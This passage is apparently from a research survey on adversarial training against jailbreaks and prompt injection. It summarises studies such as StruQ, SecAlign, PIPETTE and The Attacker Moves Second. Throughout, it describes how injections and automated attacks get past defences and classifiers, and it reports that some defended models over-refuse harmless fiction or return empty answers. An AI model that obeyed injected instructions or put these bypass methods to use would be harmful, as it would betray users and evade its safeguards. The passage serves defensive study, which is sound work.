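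Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern. They cite research that found some kind of pretence in 98% of the jailbreaks people were sharing, and argue that stopping them justifies refusing doubtful fiction. That may well be right for a bank's customer-service chatbot, since few customers want a story, but it's much harder to justify for a general chatbot, because people would lose legitimate games and interactive stories.

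Refusing fiction also didn't stop the attacks based on it, which weakens the argument. A set of old hand-written role-play prompts still succeeded against the CHASE model 27.8% of the time. The model therefore refused too much harmless fiction while still allowing some harmful requests presented as fiction. A model that based its refusals on the underlying request would have made fewer errors of both kinds.

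The paper concedes that the model responds to how a request is framed rather than what the user intends. The R2D2 model's sensitivity to a type of sentence seems similar to Claude v1.3's refusal of harmless role-play. All of these defences learned to react to a feature that usually accompanied attacks in the training data. This shortcut stops working when an attacker avoids that feature, and it also fails harmless users whose requests happen to include it.

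The choice of training data can discourage this shortcut. If every fictional prompt in training is an attack, a model can learn to refuse fiction without judging whether the request is harmful. CHASE balanced its harmful examples with ordinary instructions that seldom looked like its attacks, so one would expect the perfect score on such instructions and the poor score on XSTest. Adding harmless stories, games and figures of speech in the same styles as the attacks would force the model to use some other clue. A developer should then test on pairs of prompts with the same framing, only one of them harmful, because a high refusal rate on attacks alone doesn't show whether the model learned to recognize harm or only the framing.

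### Size and repeated rounds

Larger models might learn this distinction more easily, but Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness when they compared models of 7 to 70 billion weights within six families. Earlier research had suggested that larger models are harder to attack. Robustness differed widely between families, so training data and methods seem to matter much more than size. Size made a difference only for requests for copyrighted text, where the largest models did worse, perhaps because small models can't recite the text.

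That comparison covers models with their developers' ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether larger models gain more from adversarial training. A model with 70 billion weights might need fewer attacks to become equally robust, but each attack would take more computation. None of the adversarially trained open models described so far had more than 8 billion weights. Companies now offer far more capable chatbots, which may be better at judging a request by its content.

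It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders gain faster when both keep improving. CHASE offers a little evidence from three rounds in which the attacker trained against the latest chatbot and the chatbot then trained against the new attacks.

| After round | Average score, five other attacks | CHASE attacker, success rate | CHASE attacker, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 51% | 0.47 |
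| 2 | 0.16 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 76% | 0.22 |

The five other attacks became less effective with each round, though by smaller and smaller amounts. The attacker used in training got past the refusals more and more often, but the answers it obtained became vague and unconvincing, so its success rate rose while its score fell. The third round hardly lowered that score, which was 0.31 after both the second and third rounds on one of the two test sets. Three rounds on one model are too few to tell where further rounds would lead. The MT-Bench and XSTest results are for the first round, and further training in refusal may well have made them worse.

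### Forbidding a single thing

Part of the difficulty might be how much a chatbot has to refuse. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent just one kind of harm, help with making a bomb. They counted an attack as successful only if people judged that the answer gave enough practical detail to build a lethal device and went beyond an encyclopedia article.

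GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on 3,725 attacks from HarmBench, paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary requests. The three versions differ in the share of attacks in the training data. The set of attacks was fixed, and no new ones were sought against the model as it changed. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Attack in the test | Original GPT-3.5 | 11% attacks | 15% attacks | 16% attacks |
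|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321 known jailbreaks | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A hand-written prompt | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Strings found by random search | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |

Training stopped the attacks that resembled its examples. The hand-written prompt, which contained no gibberish or elaborate role-play, asked for a general discussion of one type of device. Versions of it worked at least 20% of the time on every leading model the researchers tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. But after training it still worked on all three versions of GPT-3.5. The researchers graded only ten answers per model, so the rise from 10% to 60% may be partly chance. The GPT-3.5 version that withstood the random search gave one borderline answer, and a more persistent search might have broken it.

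Classifiers placed around the model did no better as a group. Every classifier the researchers tested failed against at least one attack. Their own classifier missed only one jailbreak among the 321, but it missed that one consistently.

These models are old, and leading chatbots have since become harder to jailbreak. The experiment is still useful because it removes one of the two problems with the formula for jailbreaks. The researchers had a workable definition of harm, $H$, because they used a single forbidden subject and a strict written standard. But they had no limit on $X$, the set of inputs an attacker may use, and the most effective prompt was an ordinary question that the training examples had not covered.

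## Does adversarial training teach assistants to ignore injected instructions?

To train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, someone has to decide which requests are harmful. Training an assistant to ignore injected instructions avoids that problem, because the right output is whatever the assistant would have produced without the injected text. If the task is to write a function that tests whether a number is prime, and a stranger has added a question about dinosaurs to the material, the right output is still the function. A trainer can therefore take almost any ordinary example, add an unrelated instruction to the material and keep the original answer, much as Mądry and colleagues kept the original label for an altered photograph.

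Training of this kind stops most familiar injections in tests on open models. The results against attackers who search for new injections vary much more, and some of the trained models also became bad at their work. A test therefore has to report three rates:

- *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked tasks in which the assistant does what the attacker wants.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked tasks in which it completes the user's task.
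- *Benign utility* is the share of tasks it completes when nobody is attacking.

A low attack success rate means little by itself, because an assistant that never opens an email can't be hijacked by one. An assistant that performs well when nobody is attacking may also perform badly during an attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small agent with PromptGuard, a classifier that discards any retrieved text it flags as suspicious. The agent completed 63.9% of its tasks when nobody attacked. Under one type of attack, the attacker succeeded in only 0.2% of tasks, but the agent completed only 16.2% of them for the user. Completing the user's task doesn't prove that an agent is safe either, since it can summarise the user's email and also forward a password-reset message to an attacker.

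### Separate channels for instructions and data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tried to adapt the parameterised query, which fixed SQL injection, to language models. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately. A program joins them with reserved marker tokens and deletes any text in the data that would produce one of those tokens. This stops an attacker from forging the markers, but the model still has to learn to obey only the text in the instruction part.

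The researchers started with Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, two open models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the data. In the remaining quarter, they put a fake answer before the added instruction, as if the original task were already finished. The model was always trained to answer the original instruction.

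The added instructions came from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model had to learn to recognise them by their position rather than their content. BIPIA, a similar defence, took its injected instructions from a different source. The StruQ researchers suspect that using a different source teaches a model to ignore a certain kind of instruction wherever it appears. In their tests, a simple attack still worked 54% of the time on a BIPIA model, and the model's score for general usefulness fell from 53.9% to 26.0%.

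They attacked their own models on 208 short tasks, trying to make them print a particular word. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | Llama 7B before | Llama 7B after | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake answer with the model's usual markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP, injections rewritten by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
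| GCG, optimised strings | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

General usefulness hardly changed, rising from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and falling from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral. TAP worked better than the hand-written attacks partly because it tailored its injections to the task. Of the injections it generated against the trained models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the developer's instruction. The training injections were picked at random and usually unrelated to the task, so the models got little practice with related ones.

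Even with simple attacks, training on two kinds worked better than training on one. The researchers trained some versions of Llama without the reserved markers and tested them with six hand-written attacks. The most successful attack worked 41% of the time on the undefended model, 16% after training on added instructions alone and 3% after training on fake answers alone. None of the six worked after training on both.

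The tests did not include agents that act through tools. Chen and colleagues say that StruQ suits programs that call a language model but not web chatbots, because people are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data.

### A ranking of instructions

Two months after StruQ appeared, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI extended the idea to more than two channels in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024). They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the developer's system prompt priority over the user's messages, and the user's messages priority over text from tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should not obey an order to sell a car for a dollar.

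For instructions that fit together, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different priority levels, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they used "context ignorance", which trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. Where no such answer made sense, they trained the model to refuse.

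They used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write injections for web searches, rewarding it when it confused the target model. They put these injections into search results and kept the original answers as the training target. This is closer to the search in Mądry and colleagues' method than StruQ's ready-made attacks are, because the attacker learned from the target model's responses.

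All the published results for this model come from OpenAI. Its robustness was up to 63% higher than that of a model trained the same way without the new examples. OpenAI deliberately trained the model without examples of jailbreaks, injections through tools other than the browser, or attempts to extract passwords. Robustness to these attacks still rose by up to 34%, so what the model learned generalized beyond the attacks in its training data. But it also became more likely to refuse harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

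The tests used fixed sets of attacks that were not adapted to the finished model. Wallace and colleagues write that their models are probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. Their training also treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool's output as hostile. This makes the correct response easy to define, but it is wrong when a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in an email.

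OpenAI has since used the hierarchy in other models, including GPT-4o mini and the open gpt-oss-20b. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and accounts for the severity of violations during training.

### Teaching the wrong answer as well

StruQ only raises the probability of the right answer. In a classifier with ten labels, this also lowers the probability of the wrong ones. A language model can write so many different answers that making one more likely may barely affect another. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore show the model both the right answer, $y_w$, and the answer the attacker wants, $y_l$. They get the second answer without extra work, since the injected instruction comes from another training example that already has an answer.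 For an attacked input $x$, training reduces

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)}\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ since this training began, and the constant $\beta$ was 0.1. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training leaves the log-probability of the right answer unchanged and lowers that of the attacker's answer by 50, the exponent becomes −5 and the loss falls to about 0.007. This general method is called direct preference optimisation, and developers also use it to teach models which answers people prefer.

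In an experiment with Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the attacker's answer to about −140. SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the right answer less likely.

The researchers describe SecAlign as a simplified form of adversarial training. They prepared simple attacks in advance, 90% of them plain added instructions and 10% fake answers, rather than searching for the worst attack at every step. A GCG search takes more than half an hour per example, which would be far too slow for training. Image networks trained on similarly simple one-step attacks sometimes had no resistance to attacks found by a better search. SecAlign models, however, resisted much stronger attacks than those they had trained on. The table shows the highest success rate of any optimisation-based attack.

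| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

These attackers had the models' weights and optimised their attacks against the defended models. Hand-written attacks never worked, and the models scored as well on general usefulness as before. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that language models may be possible to secure against injections, even though image classifiers have proved difficult to secure.

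The evidence for that is thin. The researchers used the same 208 short tasks as the StruQ study, again tried to make the model produce one particular word, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer began with that word. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that searches for attack text can miss attacks, so a failed search doesn't prove that a model is secure. The main tests again left out agents.

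### Safe because it did nothing

A serious flaw in SecAlign appeared with larger models and agent tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks using tools such as email and banking. On a task that required reading a landlord's notice and adjusting a rent payment, a version of the model trained with injections only at the end of the data returned an empty answer.

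Because the injected instruction had always come last in training, the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In the rent task, the user's request came after several instructions in the system prompt, so the model ignored the request. The researchers fixed this by moving about half of the injections to the beginning of the data.

SecAlign had used training answers written by an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The new version instead used answers that Llama itself had given, before the training, to the original task and to the injected instruction. The table compares these choices on AgentDojo.

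| Position of injections and source of answers | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| Always at the end, Llama's own answers | 15.5% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Beginning or end, text-davinci-003's answers | 15.5% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Beginning or end, GPT-5's answers | 57.7% | 56.9% | 7.7% |
| Beginning or end, Llama's own answers | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

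The two versions with a perfect security score completed fewer than one task in six. A comparison based only on attack success would favor them over the version with a 1.9% attack success rate, which completed far more tasks.

GPT-5 writes much better than Llama 3.3, but training Llama on GPT-5's answers protected it less than training it on its own. The researchers attribute this to Llama spending part of the training learning GPT-5's style instead of learning to ignore injections. Training a model on its own answers avoids this problem. The model doesn't have to be secure already to write these answers, because it is given the original task without the injection.

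The training examples were ordinary instructions without tools, but the protection still carried over to agents. It also carried over to web browsing, though the evidence there is weaker because attacks reached their final goal against the undefended model only 2.4% of the time. The 70B model lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight tests of usefulness. He et al., who were testing a rival method, found a larger loss with the 8B model. Without an attack, it completed 29.9% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 40.2% for the original Llama.

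Like StruQ, Meta-SecAlign relies on the developer to put all untrusted text in the right channel. If a program passes on a hostile email as part of the user's message, the model isn't trained to ignore the instructions in it.

### Rewarding an agent for finishing the job

The methods so far train a model to reproduce or prefer a particular answer. An agent may need ten actions to finish a task, and once it takes an unexpected step, a recorded list of actions no longer tells it what to do next. Reinforcement learning lets the agent try the whole task and then scores the outcome. In the basic version that He and colleagues tested, the reward for an attacked task was

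$$r = u\,(1-a)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and $a$ is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The agent gets nothing for obeying the injection, but it also gets nothing for refusing to continue.

They compared this with supervised training, which taught the agent to repeat the actions it took when there was no injection. The attacks came from RL-Hammer and PISmith, two programs that train a language model to write injections. The table shows benign utility on AgentDojo for two small open models.

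| Model and source of attacks | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 15.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 16.5% | 25.8% |

In every case, reinforcement learning preserved more of the agents' usefulness, but supervised training protected better against new attacks. The simple reward may explain some of the remaining loss of usefulness. An agent that ignores the injection but stops too early gets zero, the same as one that sends money to the attacker, and the score doesn't show which of its actions was the mistake.

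Developers use similar methods for their products. In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, as saying that the company had used new training techniques "to reward the model for ignoring malicious instructions". Stuckey gave no success rates and called prompt injection an unsolved problem. The training was one of several protections.

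He and colleagues cite several company accounts of combining automated attacks with adversarial training, including Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini* (2025) and OpenAI's December 2025 post on hardening Atlas, which they also list as an example of attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Both are developers' reports on their own products. More recent figures, such as the low rates Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards, are self-reported too, and it isn't possible to tell from a finished model's success rate which part of its training was responsible.

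### More successful attacks, weaker defence

An automated attacker that succeeds often may not produce the best attacks for developers to train on, He and colleagues found.

They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against Qwen3 4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of injections, and attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks.

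They used three attacks that were not part of the training: a set of prepared injections that imitate the format of a chat, TAP, and a genetic search, which creates new injections from earlier ones. TAP and the genetic search could both try about 250 injections per task. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the counts as 19 tasks and 11.

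PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups (two models, each trained with two methods) and the stronger one in the fourth. Apart from the gap of 19 against 11, the differences were only one or two tasks. Even that gap could arise by chance about once in 15 times if the two sets of results were independent, which they aren't quite, since both copies faced the same tasks. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they make it worse.

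The researchers think the attackers were repeating themselves. Both programs write a group of injections, see which ones work, and give each a score

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of $r$ in the group. If four of 16 injections succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A new trick earns no more than the fourth rewording of an old one, so an attacker that finds something effective has little reason to look further. It might tell one agent after another that the user's task is already finished. Training on thousands of such injections may teach the agent to resist that claim and nothing else.

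Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker satisfied its variety measure by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text.

### Paying the attacker for new tricks

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, rewards an attacker for finding new strategies. A language model first describes how each successful injection works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. PIPETTE then turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. One strategy is to pretend the task is finished, and another is to disguise the attacker's instruction as an entry in a to-do list.

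When a new injection succeeds, another language model judges how completely the known strategies explain it, which gives a score $E$ between 0 and 1. The attacker's extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the injection worked and 0 otherwise. A reworded version of a known trick, with $E = 0.9$, earns 0.1. A working injection that is largely new, with $E = 0.2$, earns 0.8. Strange text that doesn't work earns nothing. The program rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by going back to an earlier trick.

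The next table compares the three attackers. The rows for the two training methods show the share of the 40 tasks that the most successful of the three new attacks hijacked.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 4B:** practice tasks broken | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Hijacked after supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
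| **Llama 3.1 8B:** practice tasks broken | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Hijacked after supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the best protection in all four comparisons. PIPETTE also produced the most attacks and succeeded on the most practice tasks, so we can't credit the improvement to variety alone.

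The researchers tested the explanation more directly by measuring how well the strategies in each collection accounted for the unseen chat-format injections. For Qwen3, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stagnated or fell as its collection grew. Adding to a collection can't reduce the number of strategies in it, so the score evidently also depends on how often a strategy is repeated. The researchers haven't checked the language model's judgments against human judgments, and they don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

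PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest material contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect it, and whether the planned action serves a goal that the user authorised. A language model grades these checks during training. To find out which parts of an answer need correcting, the trainer runs the agent's own words through the network with two different notes, one telling it to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey. Each token $y$ gets the score

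$$\log\frac{p(y \mid \text{told to ignore})}{p(y \mid \text{told to obey})}$$

A token with a probability of 2% under the first note and 50% under the second scores about −3.2, so training makes it less likely. Tokens that help with the user's task usually score higher. Scoring each token gives the agent much more specific feedback than a single zero for the whole task.

Each part helped Qwen3 on the chat-format attacks. The simple reward alone cut the attack success rate from 46.2% to 3.6% and raised utility under attack from 31.9% to 45.5%, but utility without an attack fell from 61.9% to 59.8%. Adding the two checks raised utility under attack to 56.9%. With the scores for individual tokens as well, utility reached 58.1% under attack and 65.0% without an attack, the latter slightly higher than before training, and the attack success rate fell to 1.4%.

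### Under repeated attack

The harder test compared PIPETTE with earlier training methods by attacking three models with TAP and the genetic search. SecOPD, one of those methods, trains an agent to imitate a teacher that sees the material without the injection. The table gives the results for the genetic search, which did at least as well as TAP every time.

| Model and defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
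|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 17.5% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, none | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, SecOPD | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, instruction hierarchy only | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE added | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

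Across both searches, attackers hijacked the PIPETTE models in 0–10% of tasks. The first two columns cover the same 40 tasks as before, and the last covers 97 tasks without injections, so the two utility figures aren't directly comparable. They need to be reported with the attack success rate because a model can complete the user's task and still obey the attacker. Under attack, the undefended Qwen3.6 completed 97.5% of the users' tasks but also obeyed the attacker in 70%.

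The 40 test tasks were hard in one respect, because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3 4B. PIPETTE's worst result was four hijacked tasks, but with only 40 tasks, the true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The test tasks differed from the practice tasks but shared some tools and some attacker goals, such as transferring money.

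The injections also came from a limited attacker, a language model with only 4 billion weights that reacted to the agent's behaviour but had no special instructions for defeating PIPETTE. Someone who knows that the agent checks each action against the user's goal could write an injection aimed at that check, perhaps by imitating the agent's own reasoning, as Ye and colleagues did. The largest model tested had 27 billion weights, so the results may not hold for leading commercial agents. PIPETTE's training attacks also all came from the original model, with no further search for weaknesses in the trained one.

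### Variety in place of strength

For images, the success of adversarial training depended on the strength of the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues could rely on one strong attack because they had evidence that it found changes close to the worst possible within the permitted range.

Injections have no such range, and an attacker that often succeeds may be relying on one effective trick. SecAlign's ready-made attacks were weak, but nearly every example contained a different instruction, and the training protected models against optimised strings absent from the training data. Placing injections in a second position corrected a shortcut that models had learned, whereas adding more injections at the end of the data would only have strengthened it. Variety also helped in the jailbreak experiments with CHASE, where training on its more varied prompts protected the model against more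 kinds of attack than training on PAIR's did.

The attack's strength still matters, because a trainer learns nothing from an attack that always fails. Someone training an image classifier can check that strength by adding search steps and seeing whether the loss still rises. It is harder to check with injections, because a fall in the number of new strategies may mean that few are left, or only that the attacker has stopped finding them.

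## Do the defences survive attackers who adapt, and what protects chatbots now?

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had measured attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

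The defences' inventors had usually tested them against a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general search program such as GCG for a limited time. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computation. Their attacks all repeat the same loop: try some texts, score how close each came to succeeding, and use the scores to write the next batch. One version follows the gradient, which the researchers still found unreliable for text. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks, and a third keeps the most successful texts and has a language model vary them. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

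For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so an automatic judge's mistakes can't explain the high success rates.

| Defence | What it does | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
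| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate classifier | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | 71% |
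| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the material distracts a model from repeating a secret key | bypassed every time |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they show how little the earlier tests had revealed about the defences' weaknesses. On AgentDojo's ready-made injections, attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, but the reminder doesn't help if an attacker presents the harmful action as a step that the task requires.

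MELON allows a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the second run. The search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it, so hiding the second run stopped only about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Many of the injections that got past the detectors looked like routine office notes about company policy. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block real notes. People found more weaknesses than the automated search did. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while every scenario was broken by at least one person in the competition.

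### Training on attacks prepared in advance

The defences that train the model itself did no better than the others. GCG had already broken StruQ on more than half of the tasks in the StruQ paper's own tests, and the reinforcement-learning attacker now made the model produce the forbidden phrase every time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from about 2% with the ready-made injections to 96% with the adaptive search.

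Most of the attacks written by reinforcement learning imitated the style of a system prompt. StruQ deletes forged marker tokens from the data, but these attacks didn't need any. Ye and colleagues' later experiments on role confusion may explain why. The models they examined judged a text's source more by its style than by its markers.

In a later test by He and colleagues, a genetic search seldom hijacked either a smaller Meta-SecAlign model or the undefended model, so the attack was too weak to reveal much about the defence.

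Nasr and colleagues compare chatbots with image classifiers, which gained meaningful protection only from training that searched for new attacks as the network changed. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign used attacks prepared in advance, so their failure fits this pattern. Their failure doesn't show how well R2D2 or the embedding methods would do, because those search for new attacks throughout training and were not among the twelve defences tested.

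### Bounds from above and below

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked Mo and colleagues' guard prefix, a defence whose training did include search, and six other defences with full access to the models.

Their attack is related to GCG but stronger. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that the model still refused. Each figure is an upper bound, because a better attack could only lower it.

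| Defence | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard prefix | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Random changes to characters | 62% | 68% | 64% |

The guard prefix had stopped nearly all attacks in Mo and colleagues' own tests, but here it gave almost no protection. The researchers counted an attack as failed if the answer contained a refusal phrase. This probably makes the results too pessimistic, since an answer can avoid those phrases and still be useless, but the correction would have to be very large for the prefix to look robust. The prefix is only 15 tokens long, while adversarial training of the whole model can change billions of weights, so the prefix's failure is only a warning about the stronger methods.

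The perplexity filter has a similar history. Jain and colleagues could hardly get past it in 2023. In a more detailed test on Llama 3 8B, the new attack beat the filter 99.3% of the time, and it still succeeded 88.0% of the time when the researchers cut the search to 100 steps. But when they aimed to fool only the chatbot with that shorter search, and not the filter as well, the success rate fell to 8.0%, which would have made the filter look like a good defence.

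The random defences seem far better, but the researchers themselves don't believe those figures. Their attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to turn a harmful request into something that a detector could reasonably classify as harmless. The attack probably failed because random changes to the input obscured which candidates in the search were improving. Gradient masking had misled testers of image defences in much the same way.

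Since attacks can't settle the matter, Chen and colleagues also proved a lower bound, by applying randomised smoothing to a detector that checks many altered copies of a text. Let $f(z)$ be 1 if the detector flags the copy $z$ as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over all the copies of a text $x$, the result is

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z\mid x)}\,[f(z)]$$

Random masking is the easiest kind of noise to work through. Suppose it hides each token with probability $\beta$, independently of the others, and the attacker has replaced $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$ the mask hides all the replaced tokens, and the copy then looks exactly as it would have without the attack. Even if the attacker wins in every other case,

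$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \;\ge\; g(x) - (1-\beta^d)$$

If the detector flags 95% of the copies of a harmful request and the mask hides 90% of the tokens in each copy, at least 54% of the copies will still be flagged after an attacker replaces any five tokens. With six replacements, the guaranteed share falls to 48%. A rule that blocks a request when more than half of its copies are flagged is therefore certain to withstand any five replacements. However, it is hard to get a detector to recognise a harmful request 95% of the time when it sees only a tenth of the tokens.

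In practice the guarantees are small. With random replacement as the noise, a detector based on GPT-4o withstood an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the request. One based on Llama 3 8B withstood an average of 6.41, but the attacker could change only a padded region of the text.

Within these limits the guarantee holds against every possible attack, which no experiment can establish. But these limits are so small that they exclude nearly every jailbreak people use. The proof also covers only the detector's decision, so it gives no protection against a request that the detector never recognised as harmful. The results near 0% show that working attack strings exist and that someone with the weights can find them, but an attacker without the weights might need far longer or might never succeed.

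### What an outside attacker has to pay

Defenders can fairly reply that few real attackers work under such conditions. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed ample computing power to test whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a group of processors can break it in a day. When they attacked detectors, their search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

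Someone attacking ChatGPT or Claude normally has neither the weights nor such a score. Every attempt costs money, and the company may notice the attempts and close the account. Even if a successful attack exists, these obstacles can protect a chatbot by making the attack take more effort to find than the attacker will spend. The best evidence on how much effort is needed comes from attacks on safeguard classifiers.

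A safeguard classifier is more like an image classifier than a chatbot is. It chooses from a fixed set of labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless". A request for help with a weapon keeps its label when someone translates it or puts it in a story, so a trainer can disguise the request in many ways and reuse the label. The classifier doesn't have to write a good answer, so training it more heavily won't make the chatbot worse at mathematics. But attackers can still send any text, and the detectors in the table above also had only a few labels.

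Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, are the best-known example. Anthropic generated the classifiers' training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called the "constitution". People then spent more than 3,700 hours trying to get past the classifiers, and only one attack fully succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, later broke the classifiers with an automated attack. The attack, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, learns only from whether the system blocks each message. It produced a universal jailbreak, text that also worked with harmful questions it hadn't been optimised on.

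| | Constitutional Classifiers | Input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent during the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score on new harmful questions | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The score measures how many of the required technical details the answers contained. For Constitutional Classifiers, the average rose from 0% to 25.5%, and simple changes to how the questions were asked then raised it to 68%.

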